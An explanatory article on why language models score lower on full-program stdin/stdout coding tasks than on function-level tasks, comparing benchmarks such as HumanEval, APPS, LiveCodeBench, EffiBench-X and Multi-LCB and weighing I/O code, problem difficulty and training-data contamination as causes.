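# Function-level and full-program code generation by language models: why programs that use stdin and stdout score lower

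## What does each kind of task ask a model to write?

Code generation means producing a program from a description in ordinary language. Researchers measure how well large language models do this with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of programming problems with tests that a correct answer must pass. The problems come in two formats. In a function-level task, the model is given a function's name and arguments and writes its body, and the tests call the function directly. In a full-program task, the model writes a complete program that runs on its own, reading its data as text from standard input (stdin) and printing its answer as text to standard output (stdout). The tests supply the input and check the printed output.

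Models usually score lower on full-program tasks, possibly because the programs must read and print text. The problems may also be harder, since most come from programming contests. The software that runs the tests may reject correct programs, and models may have seen far more functions than contest programs in training. To tell these causes apart, we need to know what the model has to write in each format. The format names are a little misleading, because function-level tests often use stdin and stdout too.

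### Testing code by running it

Researchers used to grade generated code by comparing it with a known solution using BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts overlapping runs of words. BLEU works badly for programs because two correct programs can look completely different. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that presented OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that incorrect programs often got higher BLEU scores than correct ones. In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) found that BLEU rose as problems got harder, even though the models solved fewer of them.

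Both groups therefore ran the code. The software that does this, called a harness, adds whatever code the tests need to the model's answer, runs the result on each test and checks whether the answer passed. Usually an answer counts as correct only if it passes every test. Running unknown code is risky, so Chen and colleagues built a sandbox, an isolated environment that kept generated programs from altering the host machine or reaching the network. Harnesses also set a time limit. Chen and colleagues allowed three seconds when they tried Codex on APPS, a benchmark of 10,000 Python problems that Hendrycks and colleagues had collected from coding websites. They separately counted the programs that ran out of time without giving a wrong answer.

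Most problem statements show a few example inputs with their outputs, called sample cases. Hidden tests, which the model does not see, determine whether its answer counts as correct. *CodeJudge-Eval* (2024), which reuses the test half of APPS, notes that every problem there has at least one test that the statement does not show. In the training half, *Dr. Boot* (2025), a thesis on teaching models to repair their own programs, found that the sample cases and hidden tests matched exactly in 89 of 1,951 problems, so a program that merely reproduced the sample outputs would pass.

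Sample cases also help the model by showing what the input and output look like. When Chen and colleagues tested Codex on APPS, they put one example into the prompt as a formatting hint. They also used the samples as a filter, generating 1,000 programs per problem and keeping those that passed the three examples in the statement. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), the paper on DeepMind's system for contest problems, reports that some APPS statements have only one or two examples and a few have none.

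### The pass@k score

A model can write different programs for the same problem, because the software that runs it normally picks each next piece of text partly at random, so benchmarks sample several answers. The usual score is pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled answers passes all the tests.

The simplest way to estimate it is to generate exactly k answers per problem and see whether any passes, but the result then jumps about from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number n of answers, count the number c that pass, and compute

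$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[\,1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\,\right]$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose k answers that are all wrong. The fraction is the share of selections with no correct answer, so one minus the fraction is the share with at least one. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all problems in the benchmark.

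Suppose a model writes five answers to a problem and two of them pass, so n = 5 and c = 2. There are 10 ways to choose two of the five answers, and 3 of those pairs contain only wrong answers, so the estimated pass@2 for this problem is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. If the benchmark has one other problem and all five answers to it fail, that problem scores 0 and the benchmark's pass@2 is the average of the two, 0.35.

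The estimator above is unbiased for any n of at least k. Chen and colleagues used it with n = 200 and values of k up to 100. They show that the simpler method, which takes the observed success rate of 2/5 and computes 1 − (3/5)² = 0.64, gives results that are too low on average because it can count the same wrong answer twice.

With k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, the share of answers that pass. Scores are much higher at larger k. On HumanEval, the function-level benchmark that Chen and colleagues released with Codex, the 12-billion-parameter Codex model scored 28.8% at k = 1 and 46.8% at k = 10. So scores are comparable only at the same k, and a high pass@100 is useful in practice only to someone who can pick a correct program out of a hundred.

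### One problem in both formats

Take a small problem: given n integers and a number k, count the pairs that sum to k. (These are the letters a contest would use, and they have nothing to do with the n and k of pass@k.)

As a function-level task, the model receives a signature, which is the line that states the function's name, its arguments and often their types. A short description goes with it:

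```python
def count_pairs(nums: list[int], k: int) -> int:
    """Return how many pairs of positions i < j
    have nums[i] + nums[j] == k."""
```

A test is a line of code that calls the function and compares the value it returns with the right one:

```python
assert count_pairs([1, 5, 3, 3, 3], 6) == 4
```

This solution passes:

```python
def count_pairs(nums: list[int], k: int) -> int:
    seen = {}
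    total = 0
    for x in nums:
        total += seen.get(k - x, 0)
        seen[x] = seen.get(x, 0) + 1
    return total
```

The loop goes through the list once and keeps a tally of the numbers so far. For each new number x, it adds the count of earlier numbers equal to k − x. In the test, the 5 pairs with the earlier 1, the second 3 pairs with one earlier 3, and the last 3 pairs with two, which makes four pairs. The function needs no I/O code, which turns input text into values and the result back into text, because it receives a list and returns an integer.

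A contest would pose the same problem like this:

> You are given n integers and a number k. Count the pairs of positions i < j whose numbers sum to k.
>
> Input: the first line contains n and k (2 ≤ n ≤ 200,000). The second line contains the n integers, separated by spaces.
>
> Output: print one integer, the number of pairs.
>
> Sample input:
> `5 6`
> `1 5 3 3 3`
>
> Sample output:
> `4`

A test is now a pair of texts, one to feed in and one to expect back. Here is a correct program, with comments on the lines that the function did not need:

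```python
import sys                                  # import, for the I/O code

def main():                                 # structure
    data = sys.stdin.read().split()         # I/O code: read
    n, k = int(data[0]), int(data[1])       # I/O code: convert
    nums = [int(t) for t in data[2:2 + n]]  # I/O code: convert
    seen = {}
    total = 0
    for x in nums:
        total += seen.get(k - x, 0)
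        seen[x] = seen.get(x, 0) + 1
    print(total)                            # I/O code: convert and print

main()                                      # entry point
```

The same five lines solve the problem in both answers. The program also has four lines of I/O code, an import for that code, and two lines that define and call a main function. With 200,000 numbers, a solution that compared every pair would need about 20 billion comparisons and would exceed the time limit as either a function or a program.

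Some full programs need fewer extra lines. Hendrycks and colleagues show an eight-line program that counts the even substrings in a string of digits. It was written by GPT-2, a 2019 model that they had trained further on code, and it passes all 18 tests. Two lines read the input, one prints the answer, and there is no main function.

A program may need several steps to read its input. *Dr. Boot* reproduces an APPS problem about a road network. The first input line holds four integers: the number of settlements, the number of roads and two possible travel times. Each road then has its own line of three integers, and the answer is a single line with one number for every settlement. A function would receive the roads as a list, but a program has to build that list before it can work on the network. It must read the number of roads from the first line, loop that many times and split each line.

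### Who writes the I/O code

In the copy of HumanEval on Hugging Face, each problem comes with a Python function named `check`, which takes the model's function as its argument and calls it on ordinary Python values. The model's function and its tests run together in Python, so values such as lists don't have to be converted to text and back.

That arrangement gets awkward when a benchmark covers several programming languages, and many function-level harnesses do something else. Qing, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *EFFIBENCH-X*, built a benchmark of 623 contest problems in six languages, among them Python, C++ and Java, to measure how fast and how memory-hungry generated code is. Of these, 338 are function-level and 285 are full-program. For the function-level ones they store every test input as text. Each problem has a template for each language, with a gap into which the harness pastes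 the model's function. The template reads the input text from stdin, converts it to the types that the function takes, calls the function, converts the returned value to text and prints it. For the pair problem, a template of this kind could be as short as this:

```python
# the harness pastes the model's count_pairs here

nums = [int(t) for t in input().split()]  # read, convert
k = int(input())                          # read, convert
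print(count_pairs(nums, k))               # call, convert, print
```

The template and the model's function together make a full program that reads input, converts it, computes a result and prints it, just as a contest answer does. But the template already includes the I/O code, whereas in a contest task the model has to write it.

The people who make a template also choose the input layout, so they can pick one that is easy to parse. Qing and colleagues use only simple forms, such as values separated by commas or spaces. In a full-program task, the contest's author chooses the layout, and the model has to work it out from a paragraph of prose.

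Templates are also tested before use. Qing and colleagues had a language model write the templates that handle I/O in their function-level tasks, then ran each template with a known correct solution on all 100 of the problem's tests. If a test failed, they gave the template, the solution and the error message to OpenAI's o3-mini model for repair. If the template still failed after three attempts, they flagged the problem for a person to inspect. A model that answers a full-program task in the ordinary way writes its I/O code once, along with everything else, and one mistake there can make it fail every test. Every model in their comparison scored lower on the full-program problems, though these are also different problems from the function-level ones.

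### What the full-program form adds

The most visible addition in a full program is reading and converting the input text. A signature such as `count_pairs(nums: list[int], k: int) -> int` gives the number, order and types of the inputs and the type of the answer. A contest statement usually has the same information, but spreads it over the description, the input section and the sample cases. The model must also identify numbers that are there only to help with reading, such as n in the pair problem, which is the length of the list. The function doesn't need n, so the signature leaves it out.

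A function returns a value, and whoever writes the test decides how strictly to compare it. For example, the HumanEval test for a function that computes the mean absolute deviation of a list accepts any result within a millionth of the right one. A full program prints text, so its formatting can matter too. One contest problem in APPS requires only the name of the winner of a two-player game, without quotation marks, so a program that printed the right name in a full sentence would fail a plain text comparison. Some benchmarks reduce this problem with a checker, a program that judges an output by its meaning. Qing and colleagues use one for every problem, in both formats, which converts the expected and printed output back into values before comparing them.

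A program also needs an entry point, the place where execution starts. In Python, defining a function does not run it, so the contest answer above would print nothing without its last line. In C++, Java and Go, the program needs a function named `main`. In function-level tasks, the harness calls the function, so the model does not have to write an entry point.

Imports are a smaller matter. The contest answer needs Python's `sys` module only because of how it reads its input, and a function-level answer to the same problem needs no import. Function-level prompts sometimes include the imports their signatures rely on. For instance, the prompt for the mean absolute deviation function starts by importing the `List` type.

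Finally, a full-program task lets the model choose how to organize its code. It can write a single run of statements, a main function, several helper functions, or classes, whereas a signature specifies one function with a given name and job. Of the model-written programs that Hendrycks and colleagues print, one puts all its work in a function called `resolve` and calls it at the end, and another opens with ten lines of imports and then runs from top to bottom.

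Function-level set-ups can limit what a model writes outside the requested function. When Chen and colleagues sampled answers for HumanEval, they cut off the model's output as soon as a new unindented line began with `class`, `def`, `if`, `print` or a comment sign, because Codex would otherwise continue with more functions and statements. The model therefore could not write a second top-level function, a main block or a closing print statement, all of which a contest program may need.

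How much guidance a function-level task gives the model depends on the quality of its signature. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) found some odd signatures in their own function-level benchmark, such as functions that take a list and its length as separate arguments. They edited 426 problems by hand to give them standard signatures, clear descriptions and accurate tests. On 100 problems they tested in both versions, the share their model solved rose from 63% to 79%. The edits changed several things at once, so the signatures account for only part of the gain, but the result suggests that function-level tasks can be badly posed too.

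### Which benchmarks use which format

HumanEval and MBPP contain only function-writing problems. HumanEval has 164 problems, each with a signature and a description, and an average of 7.7 tests per problem. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand to avoid contamination, where test problems or close copies of them appear in a model's training data. Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, which had more than ten public repositories with solutions to problems from the contest site Codeforces.

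Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), a benchmark by Austin and colleagues, has 974 Python problems written by crowdworkers. Most descriptions are one sentence long, and the reference solutions average 6.8 lines. Austin and colleagues asked the crowdworkers to solve each problem with one self-contained function that prints nothing to the screen. Each problem has three assert tests, and the standard prompt includes all three, so the model is given the tests used to score it.

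Benchmarks at the other end use contest problems in their original form and require full programs. They include CodeContests, which DeepMind published with AlphaCode, and benchmarks drawn only from Codeforces. The AlphaCode paper notes that CodeContests' training problems overlap with the test problems of APPS, so APPS is not a fair test of a model trained on CodeContests.

APPS has both formats, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "Call-Based Format" and "Standard Input Format". The prompt gives the label near its end, just before the word "ANSWER". Call-based problems generally come with starter code, which is partial code that the model has to copy into its answer. The starter code is often a bare signature, and in problems from the practice site LeetCode it is typically a class named `Solution` with one empty method. Standard-input problems generally have no starter code.

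*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) also has both formats. It collects new problems from contest sites as they appear and records their release dates, so that a model can be tested on only the problems newer than its training data. The problems have 17 tests on average. The benchmark leaves out problems with several correct answers, since those would need a checker. The table gives the number of problems in each format for the benchmarks that mix them.

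| Benchmark | Function-level | Full-program | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, training half | 3,062 | 1,938 | *Dr. Boot* |
| APPS, test half | 38 | 4,962 | *Dr. Boot* |
| LiveCodeBench, May 2024 | 235 | 276 | Jain and colleagues |
| EffiBench-X | 338 | 285 | Qing and colleagues |

About 61% of the training problems in APPS are function-level, but less than 1% of the test problems are. A score on the APPS test set therefore measures almost only full-program generation, and a model trained on the training set practises mostly on a format that is rare in the test set.

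LiveCodeBench and EffiBench-X are closer to an even split between function-level and full-program problems, but in both of them the format depends on the source website. Every function-level problem comes from LeetCode. The full-program problems come from other sites, chiefly AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, with CodeChef second in EffiBench-X. The sites have different authors and grade difficulty on their own scales, so a "hard" problem on one may not match a "hard" problem on another. In LiveCodeBench, 43 of the 235 LeetCode problems are labeled "hard", compared with 77 of the 267 from AtCoder. When a model does worse on the full-program half of either benchmark, the cause could be the format, the difference between sites, or both, and the scores alone can't show which.

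## How far apart are the measured success rates?

The 26 models that Qing and colleagues tested on EffiBench-X scored 3 to 29 percentage points lower on full programs than on functions, with an average gap of 16 points. Much of the gap is probably due to harder problems, since the full-program problems come from different websites. The best models of 2026 solve about 90% of a similar mix of problems, which leaves less room for a gap.

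### Codex in 2021

Chen and colleagues made an early comparison by running the 12-billion-parameter Codex model on HumanEval, which is all function-level, and on the test half of APPS, which is almost all full-program. Their results are dated, since the best models now solve nearly all of HumanEval. Chen and colleagues scored each of the three APPS difficulty levels separately.

| Problems | pass@1 | pass@100 | pass@1000 |
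|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 28.81% | 72.31% | not reported |
| APPS, introductory | 4.14% | 20.20% | 25.02% |
| APPS, interview | 0.14% | 2.04% | 3.70% |
| APPS, competition | 0.02% | 1.05% | 3.23% |

With one answer per problem, Codex solved HumanEval problems about seven times as often as introductory APPS problems. When it generated a thousand answers per problem and any correct one counted, its introductory score rose to 25%, still below its single-answer score on HumanEval. Using the sample cases to choose one of the thousand programs to submit gave an introductory score of 22.78%.

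The size of the gap depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. When the number of answers per problem rose from one to 100, the ratio between the HumanEval and introductory APPS scores fell from 7 to 3.6, but the difference between them grew from 25 points to 52. The choice of measure also matters for newer models.

Slow programs account for little of the shortfall on introductory problems. Counting programs that ran out of time but gave no wrong answer as correct would have raised the score with 1,000 answers from 25.0% to 27.8%. On interview-level problems, it would have more than doubled the score, from 3.7% to 7.9%.

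HumanEval and APPS differ in more than format. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval's problems by hand and compared some of them to simple interview questions, whereas APPS takes its problems from coding websites. Jain and colleagues judged that both benchmarks have too few tests, so scores on both may be too high. Codex's training data also consisted mainly of code that doesn't resemble contest answers.

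The gap is much smaller for GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, which solved 6.4% of HumanEval and 3.9% of the introductory APPS problems. Its extra training on APPS must have helped, but it solved so little of HumanEval, the easier set, that its score on APPS could not have been more than 6.4 points lower.

### Twenty-six models on EffiBench-X

EffiBench-X allows a better comparison because it uses the same harness and the same kind of tests for both formats. The function-level problems all come from LeetCode. Of the full-program problems, 149 come from AtCoder, 93 from CodeChef, 33 from the Japanese practice site Aizu and 10 from Codeforces. Each model answered every problem in all six languages. Qing and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, to zero. Each run had a limit of ten seconds and about one gigabyte of memory.

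The table gives pass@1, averaged over the six languages, for nine of the models. The last column is the gap divided by the function-level score.

| Model | Function-level | Full-program | Gap in points | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.5% | 63.9% | 28.6 | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.6% | 57.6% | 28.0 | 33% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.5% | 47.6% | 28.9 | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.9% | 46.0% | 18.9 | 29% |
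| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 55.1% | 33.5% | 21.6 | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 41.9% | 3.1 | 7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43.0% | 22.3% | 20.7 | 48% |
| QwQ-32B | 38.1% | 35.2% | 2.9 | 8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.6% | 13.1% | 7.5 | 36% |

Stronger models tend to have wider gaps. Eight of the 26 models solved more than 60% of the function-level problems, and their average gap was 25 points. The average was 15 points for the eleven models between 40% and 60%, and 8 points for the seven models below 40%. Grouping models by function-level score exaggerates the pattern somewhat, because a lucky score raises both a model's rank and its gap. But if we rank the models by full-program score, the average gap is still 23 points for the top eight and 11 points for the bottom seven.

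Some of this is arithmetic, as with GPT-Neo. Gemma 3 4B solved only 20.6% of the function-level problems, so its gap could not have reached 28 points. Model strength matters much less when the gap is measured as a share of the function-level score, of which Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 31% and Gemma 3 4B lost 36%.

GPT-4o and QwQ-32B don't fit the pattern. Their gaps of about 3 points could be due to chance, since the selection of problems in each set could shift the difference by around 4 points. QwQ-32B also solved only 38% of the function-level problems, compared with 65% for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model from the same company. This is surprising because QwQ-32B is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Something unrelated to the format may be lowering its scores in both formats.

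The programming language made much less difference than the problem set. DeepSeek-R1's score over all 623 problems ranged from 69.0% in Ruby to 75.1% in C++, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 53.6% in Ruby to 58.6% in JavaScript.

### Is the I/O code to blame?

Qing and colleagues concluded that models have more trouble with input parsing, buffer management and other I/O work than with the core algorithm. They suggest training models more on I/O patterns. That suggestion is reasonable, since models have to write the I/O code only in the full-program tasks.

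However, they inferred the weakness from the scores, and the scores fit it poorly. If the two sets of problems were equally hard and differed only in I/O code, the last column of the table would be the share of otherwise correct programs that failed because of their I/O code. That share would be 31% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study, and only 7% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o would then have to be more than four times as reliable as Gemini 2.5 Pro at code that often takes only a few lines, which is hard to believe because GPT-4o solved half as many of the function-level problems.

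In the same study, Qing and colleagues also sorted the causes of slow code for three models. Slow I/O accounted for 17.5% of the cases for GPT-4o, 11.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If trouble with I/O caused the gap in success rates, GPT-4o should have the widest gap of the three, but it has the narrowest. This adds weak evidence against that explanation, because a program can read its input slowly and still be correct.

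So I/O code may lower models' scores somewhat, but it is unlikely to lower Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 28 points. The assumption most likely to be wrong is that the two sets of problems are equally hard.

### How harder problems can produce the gap

Contest sites that use stdin can be much harder than LeetCode. When Jain and colleagues built LiveCodeBench, they took problems from all of LeetCode's weekly and biweekly contests. They limited Codeforces to Division 3 and Division 4 contests, the site's easier rounds, and excluded problems rated above 1300 for difficulty. The remaining Codeforces problems were still harder than those from LeetCode and AtCoder, and they kept only nine. They did not report that AtCoder's problems were harder than LeetCode's, but they had already limited AtCoder to its beginner contests and excluded problems rated above 500.

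*A Study on the Impact of Natural Language Differences in Prompts* (Tokumasu, Kondo et al., 2026) cites an older comparison in which ChatGPT-3.5 solved 71% of 98 LeetCode problems and 27% of 126 Codeforces problems. This 44-point gap is wider than any in EffiBench-X, but it reflects differences in difficulty as well as format.

Difficulty has a large effect even when the format stays the same. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o solved 88.3% of the easy problems, 33.2% of the medium ones and 4.2% of the hard ones. In a more controlled test of Codex, Chen and colleagues built artificial problems by chaining simple steps, such as converting a string to lowercase and then removing every third character. Each additional step cut Codex's success rate by a factor of roughly two to three. Two more steps would therefore cut it by a factor of roughly four to nine, a range that includes the sevenfold difference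 between HumanEval and introductory APPS.

Difficulty alone could produce the pattern in EffiBench-X. Suppose, for example, that two websites each have 100 problems in the same format. Site A has 40 easy, 50 medium and 10 hard problems, and Site B has 40 easy, 10 medium and 50 hard ones. Three models of different strength try all 200 problems.

| Model | Easy solved | Medium solved | Hard solved | Score on A | Score on B | Gap |
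|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 90% | 10% | 0% | 41% | 37% | 4 |
| Strong | 100% | 90% | 20% | 87% | 59% | 28 |
| Nearly perfect | 100% | 100% | 90% | 99% | 95% | 4 |

On site A, the strong model solves 40 easy problems, 45 of the 50 medium ones and 2 of the 10 hard ones, for a score of 87. On site B, it solves 40 easy problems, 9 medium and 10 hard, for a score of 59. The gap is 28 points even though the format is the same. The weak model's gap is small because it fails nearly everything above easy, so its score hardly depends on whether the remaining problems are medium or hard. The nearly perfect model's gap is also small because it solves almost everything.

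I chose the numbers so that the gaps of the weak and strong models would be close to those of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so we can't use the example to judge how hard the EffiBench-X problems are. But it implies that a gap caused by difficulty should widen as models improve and then shrink as they approach a perfect score.

The difficulty labels in LiveCodeBench allow a rough check of how much the mix of difficulty matters. Its AtCoder problems are 37% easy, 34% medium and 29% hard, against 34%, 48% and 18% for LeetCode. If GPT-4o solved the same share of each level on both sites, it would score 46% on LeetCode and 45% on AtCoder. So for a model of GPT-4o's strength, the mix of labels would make almost no difference, which is consistent with its small gap on EffiBench-X. The labels come from different scales, though, because LeetCode assigns its own, while Jain and colleagues made the AtCoder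 ones by dividing that site's ratings at 200 and 400.

Comparisons between whole benchmarks have the same problem. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on four benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 162 of the 164 HumanEval problems but only 121 of 175 recent LiveCodeBench problems, which include both formats. The reference solutions in LiveCodeBench averaged about 30 lines, against 6 in HumanEval, and had nearly three times as many branches and loops by a standard measure. I/O code can account for only a few of the additional lines. Within LiveCodeBench, more of the models failed on problems with longer and more complex solutions.

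The same study included the hard part of BigCodeBench, a set of 148 function-level tasks that use outside software libraries. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 39 of them (26%), compared with 69% on LiveCodeBench. Sharifloo and colleagues attribute many of these failures to vague prompts and overly strict tests. Even so, the result shows that a function-level benchmark can be the harder one.

The wording of the problems also differs between sites. Tokumasu and colleagues found that the median AtCoder statement is more than twice as long as the median LeetCode statement. They also classified 74% of the AtCoder problems as stories, compared with 21% on LeetCode, meaning that the problems have a concrete character or setting and include sentences that aren't needed to solve the task. This may make it harder for a model to identify the actual problem in an AtCoder statement. How much this lowers scores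 is unclear, since their study measured the effect of translating the statements into other languages.

Difficulty alone doesn't explain the EffiBench-X results. Claude 3.5 Haiku beat GPT-4o by 10 points on the function-level problems but trailed it by 8 points on the full programs. Harder problems should lower both scores without reversing their order. Either Haiku is worse than GPT-4o at something that full programs require, or it had an advantage on the LeetCode problems that GPT-4o lacked.

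### Familiar LeetCode problems

Models may score higher on problems they saw in training. Jain and colleagues compared scores on problems from different months and found that some models did much worse on LeetCode problems released after their training data ended. The conference version of their paper reports such drops for GPT-4o, Codestral and models in the DeepSeek and Claude 3 families. The most extreme case was a DeepSeek base model with 33 billion parameters, which solved about 60% of the problems from May 2023 and almost none of the LeetCode problems from that September.

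On AtCoder, scores stayed fairly level from month to month. The models had probably trained on many older LeetCode problems and few AtCoder ones. Since every function-level problem in LiveCodeBench comes from LeetCode, contamination raises the function-level score and barely changes the full-program score. Part of the measured gap could therefore come from models having memorized LeetCode problems. The monthly scores are noisy because each two-month window has only about 40 LeetCode problems, but the drops on LeetCode line up with the models' release or cutoff dates.

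This may also help explain GPT-4o's small gap on EffiBench-X. Qing and colleagues favored problems released after October 2023, which they give as GPT-4o's cutoff date. GPT-4o, with a gap of 3.1 points, could not have trained on those problems, and neither could GPT-4o mini, with a gap of 4.5 points, if it has the same cutoff. The other 24 models came out between late 2024 and mid-2025, so their training data could include many of the LeetCode problems along with published solutions. Contamination can't be the whole explanation, since the newer models QwQ-32B and Phi-4 also had gaps under 5 points. But it would explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku overtook GPT-4o only on LeetCode problems.

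### Where scores stand in 2026

Scores on mixed benchmarks have since risen close to their ceiling. Vals AI (2026), a company that tests models on public benchmarks, ran LiveCodeBench on more than 140 model versions. As of September 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 90.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 89.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 89.5%. The top twenty models were within 4 percentage points of each other. Vals AI considers the benchmark saturated and no longer runs it on new models.

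The same list includes several of the EffiBench-X models, which scored about the same on both benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.2% on LiveCodeBench and 79.4% on EffiBench-X overall. DeepSeek-R1 scored 70.2% and 72.8%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 56.7% and 56.2%, and GPT-4o 43.4% and 43.6%. Since the two benchmarks draw on much the same sites, the 2026 scores give a fair idea of how newer models would do on EffiBench-X.

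Claude Fable 5.1's score of 90.5% on LiveCodeBench limits how large its gap can be. In May 2024, 46% of the benchmark's problems were function-level. If that share has stayed about the same, the gap would be largest if every problem the model missed was a full program. It would then have solved about 82% of the full programs, a gap of about 18 points, compared with 28.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro on EffiBench-X. The actual gap is probably smaller, because the model is unlikely to have solved every function-level problem.

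The remaining failures seem to be mostly on hard problems. Vals AI describes the models it tested as nearly perfect on easy problems, good on medium ones and still struggling on hard ones. If Claude Fable 5.1 missed only hard problems, then with the May 2024 mix of difficulties it would have missed about 39% of them, or 7% of all the LeetCode problems and 11% of all the AtCoder ones. That would be a gap of 4 points even if the format had no effect.

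These are estimates, because Vals AI publishes one overall score per model, not split by site or format. There seems to be no such split for the strongest models of late 2026. The gap in points has almost certainly shrunk, at least on problems of this kind, and the remaining gap is probably in the hard problems. To find out whether the format itself still lowers current models' scores, researchers have to give them the same problems in both formats. This is now possible because Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026) rewrote the LeetCode problems as stdin tasks in *Multi-LCB*.

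The scores near the top also call for some caution. The problems in the version that Vals AI used date from 2023 to 2025, so a model trained in 2026 could have seen all of them. The ranking also no longer follows general ability very closely. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6%, below the older and smaller GPT-5 Mini at 86.6%.

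## How much of the gap comes from the format alone?

The format alone probably lowers Python scores by a few percentage points, and by less for the strongest models. The best evidence is Multi-LCB, the version of LiveCodeBench in which every problem uses stdin and stdout. Its scores suggest that models do about 8 points worse on LeetCode problems when they write a full program instead of a function, which is half the average gap on EffiBench-X. But the function-level scores came from other people's runs, and differences in settings could account for much of the drop.

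Only a paired comparison, which gives the same model the same problems in both formats, can separate the effect of the format from differences in difficulty and familiarity. If a model repeatedly solves the pair-counting problem as a function but fails it as a program, the algorithm can't be the reason, because both versions need the same algorithm.

### Turning a function into a stdin task

Ivanova and colleagues wanted to test models in twelve programming languages. The LeetCode tasks in LiveCodeBench come with Python starter code, so keeping the function format would have required separate templates for each language. Instead, they wrote a program that converts each LeetCode task to use stdin. They did not change the AtCoder and Codeforces tasks, which already used stdin.

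The program converts all the tests, both public and hidden. A list becomes a line of values separated by spaces. For the pair-counting problem, the call `count_pairs([1, 5, 3, 3, 3], 6)` would become this input, with `4` as the expected output:

```
1 5 3 3 3
6
```

A two-dimensional array starts with a line that gives the number of rows, and each row then gets its own line. The array `[[1, 2], [3, 4, 5]]` becomes:

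```
2
1 2
3 4 5
```

The program also rewrites the examples in the problem statement as sample inputs and outputs and adds them to the prompt. The prompt keeps the original statement, including examples in LeetCode's notation, such as `enemyEnergies = [3, 2, 2], currentEnergy = 2`. After the statement, it has an instruction to read from stdin and print to stdout, a note about the row count of two-dimensional arrays, and the sample input, with `3 2 2` on one line and `2` on the next. It omits the starter code, so the model has to infer from the samples which line holds which argument.

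Unlike a typical contest layout, this one gives a list without its length. The contest program in the first section expects the length and the target sum on the first line, so given the converted input above, it would take 1 as the length and 5 as the target, and print 0. Many contest programs also read the whole input at once and split it at every space and line break, which loses the boundary between two consecutive lists. A model that defaults to contest-style input code could therefore fail a converted task even if it can solve the underlying problem.

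Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, used a similar rule to convert all their training and test problems to one format. Each argument goes on its own line, and a list becomes space-separated values on a single line. The call `work("a", [1, 2, 3])` becomes the line `a` followed by the line `1 2 3`. The rule as they state it has no row count, so a matrix flattened this way would lose its row boundaries. They also converted the examples in the problem statement to this format, whereas Ivanova and colleagues showed the model both notations.

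### Seventeen Python scores

Ivanova and colleagues checked whether the conversion had made the benchmark harder by comparing their Python scores with published LiveCodeBench scores for the same models and the same range of release dates. In the published runs, the LeetCode tasks were still functions.

| Model | Problems released | Original score | Multi-LCB score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
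| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 | Feb–May 2025 | 74.1% | 74.0% | −0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Feb–May 2025 | 68.7% | 66.3% | −2.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | Feb–May 2025 | 66.0% | 64.0% | −2.0 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | Feb–May 2025 | 65.6% | 64.4% | −1.2 |
| OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron-1.1-32B | Feb–May 2025 | 61.4% | 56.0% | −5.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Feb–May 2025 | 57.4% | 55.0% | −2.4 |
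| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Feb–May 2025 | 55.7% | 58.9% | +3.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 | Feb–May 2025 | 51.8% | 43.8% | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Oct 2024–Feb 2025 | 65.7% | 64.3% | −1.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | Oct 2024–Feb 2025 | 63.5% | 56.7% | −6.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Oct 2024–Feb 2025 | 62.6% | 61.0% | −1.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Oct 2024–Feb 2025 | 57.5% | 49.1% | −8.4 |
| Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct | Oct 2024–Feb 2025 | 24.7% | 19.8% | −4.9 |
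| OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron-1.1-32B | Aug 2024–Feb 2025 | 69.9% | 65.3% | −4.6 |
| OlympicCoder-32B | Aug 2024–Feb 2025 | 54.5% | 52.3% | −2.2 |
| OlympicCoder-7B | Aug 2024–Feb 2025 | 40.7% | 35.6% | −5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | Aug 2024–Feb 2025 | 28.3% | 27.6% | −0.7 |

(For Qwen3-8B, Ivanova and colleagues print a change of −8.6, but the two scores differ by 8.4.)

They report an average deviation of about 3 points and conclude that the conversion adds "no artificial difficulty for Python tasks." They attribute the differences to ordinary variation between leaderboard runs.

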